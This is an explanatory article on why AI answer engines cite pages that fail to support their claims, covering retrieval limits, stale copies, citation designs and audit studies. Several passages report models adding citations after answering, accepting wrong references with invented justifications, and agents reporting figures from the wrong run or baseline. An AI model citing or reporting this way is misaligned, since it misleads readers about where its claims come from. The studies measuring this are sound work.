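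The snippets can be short compared with the pages. Engines measure text in tokens, pieces of about four characters each. At launch, Perplexity's search service for developers extracted up to 1,024 tokens per page by default, according to TestingCatalog's *Perplexity unveils Search API for startups, enterprises, and agent builders*. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and a research paper PDF at about 125,000. By those estimates, Perplexity's default would cover about 40% of an average page and less than 1% of the paper, so the extract could easily miss the relevant passage.

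Fetching the whole page doesn't remove the problem, because the model's input is limited too. OpenAI caps the space for web search at 128,000 tokens, enough for about 50 average web pages or one typical research paper by Anthropic's size estimates. Anthropic lets developers set a limit for each page and cuts off whatever exceeds it. *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, by rhyannonjoy, reports a test with a 5,000-token limit in which the text ended partway through a web address in the site's navigation links, so Claude never reached the page's tutorial.

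### Stored copies

The text a model reads may also be out of date, because many engines read a stored copy of the page. OpenAI's tool uses live access by default, but developers can restrict it to stored content. On Amazon's cloud, the same tool reads only from Amazon's stored copies, even if the developer has allowed access to the outside web. Anthropic stores pages its tool has fetched and warns that the text may not match the latest version.

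Google Cloud's *URL context* documentation similarly warns that some information in Google's index may be stale. The tool first looks for a stored copy and goes to the live page only if it doesn't find one, according to PPC Land's *Google URL context tool now supports PDF analysis and scaled production use*. Going to the live page helps with very new pages but not necessarily with old pages that have changed, since the tool would still find a stored copy of those. Google says it can take several days to several months to revisit a page.

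Suppose Port Ellery first published 34% as the weekly figure and later corrected it to 19%. An engine with the old copy would report 34% and link to a page that now gives 19%. The model would have read its source correctly, but the citation would still fail, because the reader can only check the current page. A researcher who downloads the page a week later would also record an unsupported claim and could easily blame the model for misreading it. If the city had deleted the page, an engine with the old copy would link the reader to a dead URL.

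### Tables, scripts and PDFs

Statistics are often in the parts of a page that are hardest for software to read. Many sites use JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the reader's browser, to load charts, tables or even the main text after the page opens. Google can process such content if the site doesn't block it, but Anthropic's fetch tool can't, so Claude may receive a page without the figures a human visitor would see. In rhyannonjoy's test, a long programming tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder, without the instructions for any of its six programming options.

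Firecrawl, which sells a competing tool, tested how much this affects answers. It had Claude Opus 5.5 answer each question three times with Firecrawl's tool and three times with Anthropic's. On pages that rely on JavaScript, Claude got 90% of the answers right with Firecrawl's tool and 10% with Anthropic's. Firecrawl chose the test and has an interest in the result, so the exact gap may not hold elsewhere. But Anthropic's own description of its tool also gives reason to expect a large gap.

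PDFs and tables cause a different problem, because text extraction can keep the figures but lose their arrangement. If the Port Ellery survey had a table with a column for each year and a row for each frequency, simple extraction could turn it into "2023 2024 Weekly 17% 19% Monthly 31% 34%". A careful reader could still work out that 34% is the monthly figure for 2024. Merged cells, footnotes or a table that runs over two pages would make this much harder, and a model could easily attach a figure to the wrong row.

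Newer tools handle some of this better. PPC Land reports that Google's page-reading tool can interpret tables and layout in PDFs as well as extract their text. Anthropic's fetch tool extracts text from PDFs automatically but rejects files that are neither text nor PDF, so it would reject a chart saved as an image. No one seems to have published data on how often answer engines lose or scramble tables, so the number of wrong statistics that result is unknown.

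If Amazon's tool has no stored copy of a page, the model may report the failure to the user or may answer from "the best information it has", which could come from a snippet, another page or its training data. If the model then cites the page it could not read, the reader gets a link to a source the model did not use.

### Passages without their headings

Even when the text is extracted intact, a passage may not make sense without the rest of the page. In a company's annual report, the sentence "Revenue rose 12%" might come under the heading "Europe" in a chapter on 2023. If the system splits the page between the heading and the sentence, the passage no longer shows which region or year the figure is for. A model answering a question about worldwide revenue in 2024 may then assume the figure is for that region and year.

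Rashkin and colleagues' "He was 25 years old" has the same problem. Here, though, a reader can find the missing context by opening the linked page. The model can find it only if the system passes the heading along with the passage or the model opens the page itself.

There is little evidence on how much this matters. Silktide, a company that sells website software, argues that a claim that depends on the heading above it often can't be understood once a system extracts it. Silktide uses this to explain why high-ranking pages go uncited, but doesn't measure how often models get a year or company wrong. Its claim that AI models never read a page in full is too strong, because the tools from Google and Anthropic can supply a whole page if it fits.

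Google tells website owners that they don't need to break their pages into small pieces, because its systems can understand several topics on one page and show the relevant part. This is some evidence that the systems can find the right passage, but not that the model reads the passage together with its heading.

### What outsiders cannot see

Each company reveals a different part of this process. OpenAI's records for developers usually include the search queries, but its list of consulted URLs doesn't show which passages the model read from each page. Anthropic returns the queries and the address, title and date of each result, but it encrypts the results' text, so developers can read only the short quotations attached to citations. Its separate fetch tool returns a page's text in readable form. Google explains fan-out in general terms, but users see only an AI Overview's answer and links.

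Companies could reveal more without inventing new technology. According to the Cambridge study, existing software can already record every page a model retrieves, along with a score for its relevance. Also according to the study, publishers could use such records to demand higher payments, which gives Google a reason not to release them.

Without those records, an outsider who finds an unsupported claim can rarely tell what caused it. If an engine reports 34% and the page gives 19%, the model may have misread the page, or it may have accurately repeated an old copy, a shortened snippet or a scrambled table. The reader sees the same error in each case, but a better model would fix only the misreading.

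## How sources are assigned to claims

Even when the model has the right passages, the kinds of citation errors that occur depend largely on whether sources are assigned before, during or after the writing of the answer.

### Three designs

| Design | Input | Steps | Output | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citing while writing | The question and a set of passages, each with an identifier | The model writes a sentence, adds the identifier of a passage as a marker, and goes on to the next sentence | Text with markers in it | A well-formed marker for the wrong passage |
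| Evidence first | The question and a set of passages | The model selects the passages or phrases it will use, then writes each sentence from its selection | Text with a source already fixed for each sentence | A sentence that goes beyond the selected evidence |
| Matching afterwards | A finished answer without citations, and pages to search | Software splits the answer into claims, scores pages against each claim and attaches the best match | The same answer with links added | A page that resembles the claim but doesn't support it |

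A model that cites while writing predicts each citation marker as it does any other text, without having to check the source passage first. After a statistic about cyclists in Port Ellery, the city's cycling strategy may be almost as probable a citation as its travel survey, although only the survey contains the figure. *C²-Cite* (2026), which presents a training method for this design, describes it as efficient because a single pass produces both the answer and the citations. The drawback is that the design relies on the model to interpret the prescribed citation format precisely.

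When a model selects its evidence first, the source is set before it writes the sentence. It might select the words "19% at least once a week" from the survey and write only from those. It is then unlikely to link to another page, but it can still select the wrong words or turn "at least once a week" into "every day". Wallat and colleagues cite *Attribute First, Then Generate* (Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) as an example of planning an answer around its citations.

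Systems that match sources to claims after the answer is written commonly do so in one of two ways. In the first, the model answers from its training, and the system then searches for evidence. In the second, the model reads retrieved documents before it answers, but a separate search finds the citations. That search may not return the page a sentence was based on, in which case the system cannot cite it. *C²-Cite* also describes methods that examine the model's internals, such as its attention patterns, to trace which passages influenced each sentence. These methods work with models that have had no special training, but the extra stage requires more computation.

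Some systems combine the designs. Command R+, a model Cohere trained to write answers with citations, first predicts which retrieved documents are relevant and which it should cite. It then writes an answer without citations, and finally a version with them.

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) used four datasets to compare citing sources while writing an answer with adding or verifying citations afterwards. They found a consistent trade-off in which methods that cited more of the text tended to cite it less accurately. Citation quality depended mainly on retrieval under both approaches, so a better method of assigning sources can't make up for retrieving poor pages.

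### Matching by similarity: an invented example

Suppose an engine has written "In Port Ellery, 19% of adults cycled to work every week in 2024", and software must choose which of two passages to cite. For each passage, the software divides the number of distinct words the passage shares with the claim by the number of distinct words in the two texts combined. This measure is called Jaccard similarity, and a score of 1 means that both texts use exactly the same words. The passages and figures in this example are invented.

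| Passage | Words in common | Different words in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The city's 2024 survey found that 19% of adults in Port Ellery cycled to work every week." | 12 | 17 | 0.706 |
| "In Port Ellery, 17% of adults cycled to work every week in 2023." | 10 | 14 | 0.714 |

The software picks the 2023 passage, which has the wrong year and percentage. The 2024 passage contains every word of the claim but scores lower because it has five extra words: "the", "city's", "survey", "found" and "that". The scoring gives the percentage and the year, which matter most to the reader, no more weight than "of" and "to". A minimum score would not help, because both passages would clear any reasonable threshold.

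Many systems compare meanings instead of words. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how close the lists are. Filler such as "found that" then matters less. But two sentences that differ only in a year and a percentage still have very similar embeddings, so a system can still assign a claim to the wrong source.

A language model could do the matching instead, but it may also accept a source that only shares the claim's topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) gives an example from American law. A court had quoted an earlier opinion as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context", and the correct reference was to page 364 of that opinion. The researchers changed it to page 371, which discusses competition among Atlantic City casinos and doesn't contain the quoted words. GPT-5 accepted the changed reference. The study found the same pattern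 in other cases, along with invented explanations of why a page supported a statement.

### What a citation is as data

In the format that OpenAI recommends to developers, the model writes a marker containing the word "cite" and a source identifier between special characters, and it can add a range of lines. OpenAI recommends these characters because they closely match the ones in its models' training. It warns that unfamiliar formats cause more citation errors, especially when the task is hard or the model uses little reasoning effort.

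The application then has to find the markers and turn them into links. OpenAI's sample program for finding markers checks their form, skipping any identifier with a forbidden character, but does not compare identifiers with the list of retrieved sources. Unless a developer adds that comparison, an invented identifier could reach the step that creates links.

Developers who use OpenAI's own web search tool receive a finished record instead, like the one in Google's Euro 2024 example. Neither company's record contains any text from the page.

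Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes a different arrangement for documents that developers supply. Software divides each document into sentences. Claude writes its citations in a compact internal format, and software converts them into locations and quotations, so Claude can cite an irrelevant sentence but can't misquote it. Anthropic also says that the feature never cites a document or location that the developer did not supply.

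The label "Cited text" in Google's sample code could mislead people. For the Euro 2024 answer, the program prints the Al Jazeera link and, below it, this label followed by the sentence about Spain beating England. The program copies that sentence from Gemini's answer, not from Al Jazeera's article.

| Format | Pointer to the source | Part of the answer | Words from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, web search | Address and title | Start and end positions | None |
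| Anthropic, supplied documents | Document number, with a position, page or block | A block of text | The cited sentences or blocks |
| Anthropic, web search | Address and title | A block of text | Up to 150 characters |
| Google, search tool | Address and title | Start and end positions | None |

Vendors describe the cited sources as supporting the text, but none of the records in the table shows the result of checking whether they do. Google's *GroundingMetadata* cloud documentation describes a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how well each source supports its part of the answer. Gemini 2.0 and earlier models returned this score, but the field is empty from Gemini 2.5 onward, so developers now have to identify doubtful links themselves.

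The available descriptions of Perplexity's citations come from other companies. cloro, which sells data collected from AI products, reports that Perplexity shows numbered markers beside the text. AIsa, which offers access to a Perplexity model through its own service, says on its *Sonar* page that the response lists web sources in separate fields. The reader therefore relies on each number matching the right entry in a list.

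These formats also hint at which design each company uses. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) says that many leading systems have the model cite as it writes. OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation fits this, since both describe the model writing the citations itself. Google says that its model handles searching, processing and citing, but doesn't say when the model cites. The old confidence scores would fit a separate matching step, but don't prove there was one. Perplexity's numbered markers could come from any of the three designs.

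### Shifted markers and merged claims

An application can display the wrong source even when the model chose the right one. Perplexity's markers start at 1, but most programming languages number list entries from 0, so software that uses a marker as a list position without subtracting 1 will link every sentence to the source after the right one. In Anthropic's citation records, document numbers start at 0 but PDF page numbers start at 1, and the end page is the one after the last cited page. A citation to page 5 alone is therefore recorded as 5 to 6, and an application that treats the end page as part of the citation would send the reader to both pages.

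Google's cloud format measures positions in bytes, and in the usual encoding an accented letter takes two bytes. If a developer reads these positions as character counts, each accented letter before a link moves the link one character too far to the right. In a long French answer, the link could end up on the next sentence.

A single marker may also have to cover several claims. One set of sample instructions from OpenAI puts citations at the end of a paragraph unless the paragraph is long, while another puts them at the end of the supported sentence. Even one sentence can contain more claims than its source supports. In "Weekly cycling rose from 17% to 19% after the city built new lanes", the travel survey may support both percentages but contain nothing about the lanes. The reader can't tell from the marker that the survey supports only part of the sentence.

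Answer engines sometimes attach citations to the wrong part of an answer. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer, three months, has no citation, but the words "novel" and "the choice" have five between them. The user already knew the title, so those citations add nothing, and they could still raise the answer's score in a study that averages over all its citations.

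Merged claims are harder to cite. If the survey gives 19% and a census page gives 42,000 employed adults, a model can calculate that about 8,000 people cycle to work each week. Neither page contains that number, so a reader can't check it from a link to the survey alone. In Buchmann and Gurevych's Kinshasa example, software that searches for text resembling "28 March 2004" will find the report of the coup, but nothing in that text would lead it to the document that identifies the capital.

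Small models are very bad at citing the right documents. van Dort and Heuss gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, 6,808 questions that require facts from several documents. It cited exactly the required documents for about 0.1% of the questions. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the scoring missed citations in other forms, such as "from Document 1". The model is far weaker than those in current answer engines.

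### Correctness and faithfulness

A citation is correct if the source supports the claim. Wallat and colleagues argue that readers also assume something about how the answer came about, namely that the model took the claim from that source. They call a citation (*s*, *a*) faithful if it meets three conditions:

- *a* is one of the documents that the system retrieved.
- *a* supports *s*.
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

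An after-the-fact citation fails the last condition. The model produces a statement from its training and then finds a document that seems to fit. If the document does support the statement, comparing the answer with the page cannot distinguish the citation from a faithful one. Wallat and colleagues call this practice "post-rationalization". They regard citations added afterwards by a separate search as unfaithful by design, because the search plays no part in writing the answer. Citations that a model produces while writing may be faithful, but they are not guaranteed to be.

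The causal condition is hard to test directly, so they derived simpler ones. If a citation is faithful, for example, adding an irrelevant document should not change it as long as the answer stays the same. Their experiment tests this on Command R+:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites its sources.
2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, usually two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin".
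3. They add the phrase to the end of another document, where it has no factual context.
4. The model answers the question again with the altered document among its sources.
5. The researchers check whether it now cites that document for the phrase.

They did this with three kinds of document. When they used a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for documents that the system had judged relevant but the model had not cited, and 55% for documents that the model had cited for something else.

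The abstract's figure of "up to 57% of the citations" is easy to misread because it covers only the relevant but uncited documents, and only the answers in which the original phrase appeared again. Across the three kinds of document, the phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of cases. Counting the remaining answers as unaffected would lower the 57% to between 36% and 40%.

More importantly, the experiment measures how easily a planted phrase attracts a citation, not how many citations in ordinary answers are added after the answer is written. The model may have taken its first answer from the penguin article and cited it properly, then switched only because the researchers had planted the phrase in another document. The result shows that matching words can determine which document the model cites, but not that the answer came from memory.

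The researchers also tested only a compressed version of one 2024 model, on one set of questions. They acknowledge that the work is limited and that the test assumes the added text does not change how the model arrives at its answer.

### Later tests

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

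They also added a control, which asks how often the model would cite the document without the planted words. For relevant but uncited documents the answer is essentially never, because removing the words restores the original input and so the original answer. The rates in this version of the test were much lower than 57%:

| Question set | Source of the passages | Citations that followed the planted words |
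|---|---|---|
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 14.8% |
| NQ (the set that Wallat and colleagues used) | Wikipedia | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 9.1% |
| RAGTruth | Web text | 2.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as roughly one citation in seven, which fits two of the three sets. The rate for web text may be the most relevant to answer engines, but the answers in that set were also longer, and the study can't separate the effect of web text from the effect of length.

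Part of the gap between the studies comes from how they counted cases. Khan and Bhuyan included every case, whether or not the planted words reappeared in the new answer. They point out that the words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing had been planted, because the model repeated itself. The difference in counting cannot explain the whole gap, since even 36% is well above 14%. The studies also used different models and chose the planted words differently.

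The control, which leaves out the planted words, matters most for documents that the model had already cited for something else. If any citation to such a document counts as following the planted words, the model followed them in 79% to 90% of cases. In the control, it cited these documents in 100% of cases, because the test included only documents that it already cited. When only citations attached to the claim in question count, the model followed the planted words in 11% to 20% of cases.

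The same study tested three research agents that other groups had built from the Qwen model by rewarding it for correct answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model. One, R-Search, did slightly worse on all four sets, but the difference was statistically clear only for web text, where it was three percentage points. The study could have missed improvements smaller than about seven points. It also gave the agents fixed passages instead of letting them search, so they might behave differently in normal use.

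Khan and Bhuyan raise an objection to the whole method. They had told the model to answer only from the passages, and the altered passage did contain the planted words, so the model could have cited it because it was following that instruction. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits. It is hard to accept in the Heath Ledger case, where the planted words stop before the name of the role.

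van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model instead of changing its documents. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more inclined to open a citation bracket or to end the sentence.

One influential signal was at the word "Uganda" in the question. Replacing it could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. This suggests that the model had marked the name as one that also appeared in the document. The signals at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the decision to cite may rely on matching names and be partly separate from producing the answer.

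The finding agrees with the planting experiments but is not fully independent of them, since Heuss also worked on the original one. The irrelevant documents differed from the relevant ones in both the name and the fact, so a model that read carefully would also have responded to the name. A document about Uganda that didn't mention its capital would be a better test. The experiment also tests whether the model cites at all, while an answer engine usually has to choose among several sources.

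### Is a supporting source good enough?

A reader who wants to check a fact may not care how the engine found the page. A page that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany supports a sentence saying so, whether the model learned the fact from that page or in training. People also look up references for things they already know. Rashkin and colleagues developed a test that doesn't consider the model's process, and that information isn't needed to decide whether a particular link supports its sentence.

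Wallat and colleagues reply that support can be hard to judge in fields such as law and medicine, where documents are complicated. Van Dort and Heuss add that many users lack the expertise to assess the sources. These readers rely on the link partly as a sign that the answer came from a trustworthy document, which is misleading when the citation was added after the answer was written.

Khan and Bhuyan argue that after-the-fact citation falsely reassures even a careful reader, who opens the passage and finds the wording there. Their example doesn't support this, because a careful reader would be puzzled to find four stray words about Heath Ledger at the end of a cartoon's plot. The argument is stronger when the page does support the claim, but then the reader has found at least some evidence.

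When a model writes a sentence first and then searches for a page that supports it, the search tends to pass over pages that contradict it. Suppose a model learned in training that 34% of adults in Port Ellery cycle to work every week. A bicycle shop's page gives the same figure, while the city's survey gives 19%, so the matching step will select the shop's page. The citation is correct in the narrow sense that the page contains the claim, but if the model had started from the survey, it would have written the survey's figure instead.

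The difference also shows when a source changes. Another condition Wallat and colleagues propose is that if someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on another source. If Port Ellery corrects its survey page, an engine that writes from the page will give the new figure once it has the updated copy. A model that writes from memory may keep giving the old figure and link to a page that still has it.

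## Claims and numbers missing from the cited page

Even when an answer engine links to a live page on the right subject, that page may not contain the claim. This was the most common failure among the commercial models that Onweller and colleagues compared. It covers several kinds of error, some much easier to spot than others.

### Forms of the failure

In the simplest case, the cited page doesn't contain the claim. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Does the Citation Matter?*, from their audit of Google's AI Overviews on health questions. A parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included an instruction to keep the child awake, which didn't appear on any of the cited pages. The parent therefore couldn't use the links to find out whether doctors recommend this, or for how long.

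A figure can also be on the page but belong to another year, group or measure. One of the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected gave the end time of the 2026 Oscars as around 10:30 p.m. Eastern time. One source mentioned that time for the 2025 ceremony. A reader who searched that source for "10:30" would find it and might not notice the year.

Other figures are missing from the cited page because the model calculated them without telling the reader. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a collection of documents and writes cited reports on what it finds. The main example is a report that argues for hiring more health and care workers, based on a World Health Organization estimate of a global shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030 and a World Bank figure of 3.4 additional jobs for each job in the health sector. The plan for the report included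 a scenario with the indirect jobs that this multiplier implies. Multiplying the two figures gives about 37 million, a number that probably appears in neither source.

Rounding is usually less serious. In one of the system's sources, the International Labour Organization (ILO) estimated that 28.2% of young women worldwide were not in employment, education or training in 2024. The system's evidence summary rounded this to 28%. That wouldn't mislead any reader, but software that looked for an exact match would report the figure as missing.

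Dropping a qualifier changes a claim's meaning even when the number stays the same. ILO modelling projected that investment in care could create *up to* 299 million jobs, but the plan for the report called this "the 299 million care-jobs estimate". This may only be shorthand, but the same wording in a finished report would present a maximum as a forecast.

Finally, a page may contain the figure without indicating where it came from, as the Port Ellery bicycle shop's page does. Studies of unsupported claims count such a citation as supported because the figure appears on the page.

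### One claim in nine

Xu and colleagues measured how often AI Overviews make claims that their sources don't support. They had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, compare 98,020 claims from 7,491 overviews with the text of the cited pages and give each claim one of five labels:

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A page supports the claim explicitly | 84.6% |
| A page supports it only in broader terms or by inference | 4.4% |
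| The pages conflict with one another | 1.4% |
| A page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| No page contains the claim | 7.0% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% of claims. In one of the conflicts, an overview dated *Good Grief*, Dan Levy's first film as director, to 2024. Netflix gave the same year, but The Hollywood Reporter gave 2023.

About 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim, but fewer than 3% contained more unsupported claims than supported ones. A reader who checks a single claim will therefore usually find it on one of the cited pages, even if the overview has an unsupported claim elsewhere.

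The 11% figure includes some false alarms. AI Overviews about the weather often give current temperatures or wind speeds, which Google takes from a live data feed. The researchers sometimes saved the cited weather page hours or days later, after the numbers had changed, so a correct temperature could count as unsupported. In the climate category, which consists largely of weather questions, only 48% of claims passed.

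The researchers also did not collect the text of cited social media posts and videos. About 60% of the claims that were contradicted or missing came from overviews that cited at least one such source. If those sources supported all of these claims, the overall rate would fall from 11.0% to 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, particularly for claims that another cited page contradicts.

Other features of the method make the rate too low. The Oscars claim counted as supported because the model put it in the second row of the table, although the page gave the time for the wrong year. More importantly, the model compared each claim with every page cited anywhere in the overview, so a claim passed even if the evidence was on a different page from the one its sentence linked to. The rate therefore measures how often the cited pages as a group fail to support a claim, and the page linked beside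 a claim probably fails to support it more often than that.

Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each label. After resolving their differences, they agreed with 98 and found the other two too lenient. They used the same saved text as the model, so their check could not detect the errors caused by weather pages that change.

### Higher rates for health questions

Agnoli and colleagues found a much higher failure rate in September 2026. They asked Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations that OpenAI compiled to test AI models. They then checked the resulting overviews with HallOumi, a program from Oumi that assesses whether a document supports a statement.

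The program classified 47.1% of the 12,175 cited statements it could score as supported. The researchers also judged 100 statements themselves. They disagreed with the program on 19, and in 16 of those they thought the page did support the statement. Correcting for the program's strictness raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 45.3% to 68.6%. So around four in ten cited statements lacked support, compared with one claim in nine in the earlier study. Of all statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual but had no citation.

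The subject does not explain the difference. Health was the best category in Xu and colleagues' study, with 94.8% of claims supported, although it included only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the earlier questions were much simpler and point out that the two studies used different checkers. In their own data, harder questions had slightly lower support, with uncorrected rates of 52.2% for the simplest questions and 46.3% for the most complex.

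Part of the gap probably comes from what the studies counted. Xu and colleagues split each overview into single facts, about 13 on average, while Agnoli and colleagues judged longer statements, about seven per overview. If each fact had an 11% chance of being unsupported, and the failures were independent, a statement containing two facts would fail about 21% of the time. Agnoli and colleagues also compared each statement only with the pages cited for it, which is closer to what a reader does when opening a link. Both differences would tend to raise the failure rate that Agnoli and colleagues found, but nobody has run both methods on the same overviews to see whether they explain the whole gap.

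Overviews with a larger share of supported statements did not give better medical answers. Another language model, GPT-4.1, graded the overviews against criteria that physicians had written for each question, and the correlation between these grades and the share of supported statements was 0.01. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. One possible explanation is that Gemini often answers from its training and finds citations afterwards, but Agnoli and colleagues could not test this. The cited pages may also have been out of date, or the model may have learned from the same pages in training.

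An earlier project, SourceCheckup, tested medical answers from several chatbots and appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. *Generating Medical Errors*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an early version. A language model wrote 1,200 questions like those people ask on medical forums, and five leading models answered them with sources. The system then split the answers into statements and compared more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. The model that did the checking agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

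Most of the five models struggled to produce relevant sources. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, summarises SourceCheckup's further finding that working links did not ensure that the sources fully supported an answer, even when the model had retrieved documents first. The models are now old, but the results from AI Overviews suggest that the problem persists.

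### Real numbers in the wrong place

These studies cover claims of every kind, while *Beyond fabrication* examines where unsupported numbers come from. It uses data from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine AI agents each tried to write follow-up papers to 15 recent studies in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The agents ran experiments, recorded the results and wrote them up. Their complete working files were released with the benchmark, so the researchers could search them for the origin of each number.

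They took 256 numbers from 18 of the 135 submissions and labelled them by hand:

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | The files give this value for the quantity that the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value occurs only for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | Nothing in the files supports the value | 6 |
| Not a claim | The number is a setting, or the software extracted it by mistake | 45 |

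A second person labelled 48 of the numbers without seeing the first person's answers, and the two agreed on 94%. Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 came from the wrong source. The researchers had deliberately oversampled numbers that software could verify. After adjusting for this, they estimate that the share across these papers is 81%.

Some of the errors are easy to recognise as mix-ups. One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method, but in the files this was the standard deviation of another run. Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but that score belonged to the baseline, the older method that the new one was meant to improve on. In other cases, papers reported the result of a single run as the average of three.

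The count of 47 matches is weaker evidence of misplacement than it appears, because the files contain so many numbers. The researchers took 1,351 numbers from the papers and raised the last digit of each by seven units, so that 0.4583 became 0.4590. Of these altered numbers, 87% still matched something in the files. At that rate, about 46 of the 53 unsupported numbers might have matched by chance even if the agents had made them all up, and 47 did. The comparison is rough, because values close to a real result may be especially likely to match. The recognisable mix-ups are better evidence than the total, but the "overhead multiplier" of 1.57 that matched a time in seconds could easily be a coincidence.

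The proportion is also unlikely to be the same for web citations. A web page usually contains far fewer numbers than an agent's files, so a made-up figure is less likely to match one by accident. An answer engine can also take a figure from another page or from its training, so a search of the cited page will not find it. In AI Overviews, claims missing from every cited page were 2.6 times as common as claims that a cited page contradicted. That comparison includes claims without numbers, and some of the missing claims may have used a real figure for the wrong year or group.

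### Checking numbers with a program

A program can do much of the searching that a careful reader would do. For a long report with many citations, it could work in six steps:

1. Extract each number from the report, along with its unit and the words that describe it.
2. Normalise the formats, so that "19 per cent" and "19%" match, as do "42.0 thousand" and "42,000".
3. Search the page cited nearest to the number.
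4. If the number isn't there, search the other pages cited in the same section.
5. If it still isn't there, search every page cited in the report.
6. Record where the number was found and compare the words around it with those in the report.

The program also needs a rule for rounding. *Beyond fabrication* counts a value as a match if it rounds to the reported number, which means the two can differ by at most half of 10^(−*d*) when the reported number has *d* decimal places. For example, 0.87487 matches 0.8749. For percentages, the program also tries multiplying the value by 100, so 0.0804 matches 8.04%.

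The table shows example results from applying the first five steps to an invented report on Port Ellery. The report cites the travel survey beside each number in the table and a census page earlier in the section.

| Number in the report | Where the program finds it | Is the result right? |
|---|---|---|
| 19% cycled weekly in 2024 | On the survey page, as "19 per cent" | Yes |
| 42,000 employed adults | On the census page, as "42.0 thousand" | Yes, but the link beside the number is wrong |
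| 8,000 weekly cyclists | Nowhere | No, this is a false alarm: 19% of 42,000 is 7,980 |
| 31% cycled weekly in 2023 | On the survey page | No, this is a false pass: 31% is the monthly figure |

To avoid the false alarm, the program would have to try simple calculations with the numbers it has found. But trying many combinations would also produce accidental matches. It would be safer for the report to show the calculation and cite both pages.

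Each wider search also makes false passes more likely. Suppose each cited page contains 20 different whole-number percentages out of a possible 100. A made-up percentage has a 20% chance of matching one on a given page. With ten such pages, chosen independently, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%. A match on a page cited elsewhere in the answer is therefore weak evidence that the model took the number from that page, and even if it did, the citation nearest the number still links to the wrong page.

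### Comparing the words around a number

The sixth step is meant to catch false passes such as the 31%. *Beyond fabrication* tests one way of doing this. Its checker collects the words around a number in the paper and the labels attached to each matching value in the agent's files. It then calculates a score:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in both contexts combined × words in the paper's context)

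If the paper's context had nine distinct words, the label had four and they shared three, there would be ten distinct words in total. The score would be 3 ÷ √90, or about 0.32, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

A result of 0.8749 for "half-chain entropy" scored 0.38, because the label in the agent's files contained the same words. In another paper, 0.1000 matched 24 values, so a simple search would have passed it. The best match, a configuration setting, scored only 0.11, and the checker did not certify the number.

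To avoid accepting coincidental matches, the checker also repeats the process with up to ten slightly altered versions of the number. The original number must score higher than all of them. This step cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the checker accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%.

Across both samples, the checker certified 85 numbers, and people judged 78 of them (92%) to be traceable. A simple search accepted nearly all of the unsupported numbers. However, the checker certified only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the rest were also traceable (19 of 31 in the final test sample). Treating every uncertified number as unsupported would therefore be wrong more often than right.

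The researchers gave the same evidence to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers but accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. All 19 were real values from the wrong source. In the data set aside for comparing the two methods, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

Applying the checker to web pages would take some work. It ignores whole numbers that aren't percentages, because in the agents' papers these were mostly counts, list positions and years. On the web, it would therefore skip the figures for 11 million health workers and 42,000 employed adults. The checker also depends on a descriptive label for each value, but text extraction can separate the figures in a web table from their headings.

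### Support somewhere or support at the link

A claim may be well supported by the collection of sources even though its citation is wrong. Nomad handles unsupported claims and wrong citations separately. One agent investigates a question and proposes a finding. A second agent, the verifier, receives the finding without its citations, splits it into smaller claims and searches the same sources for evidence. It scores each claim as supported or not and averages the results. If the average is too low, the first agent tries again.

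Removing the citations makes the second check more independent because the verifier can't rely on the sources the first agent chose, but the check then doesn't cover the links readers will see. An average score can also hide a weak claim. In the health-worker example, the finding scored 8 out of 10 and passed, although the verifier identified the effect on workers' share of national income as only inferred.

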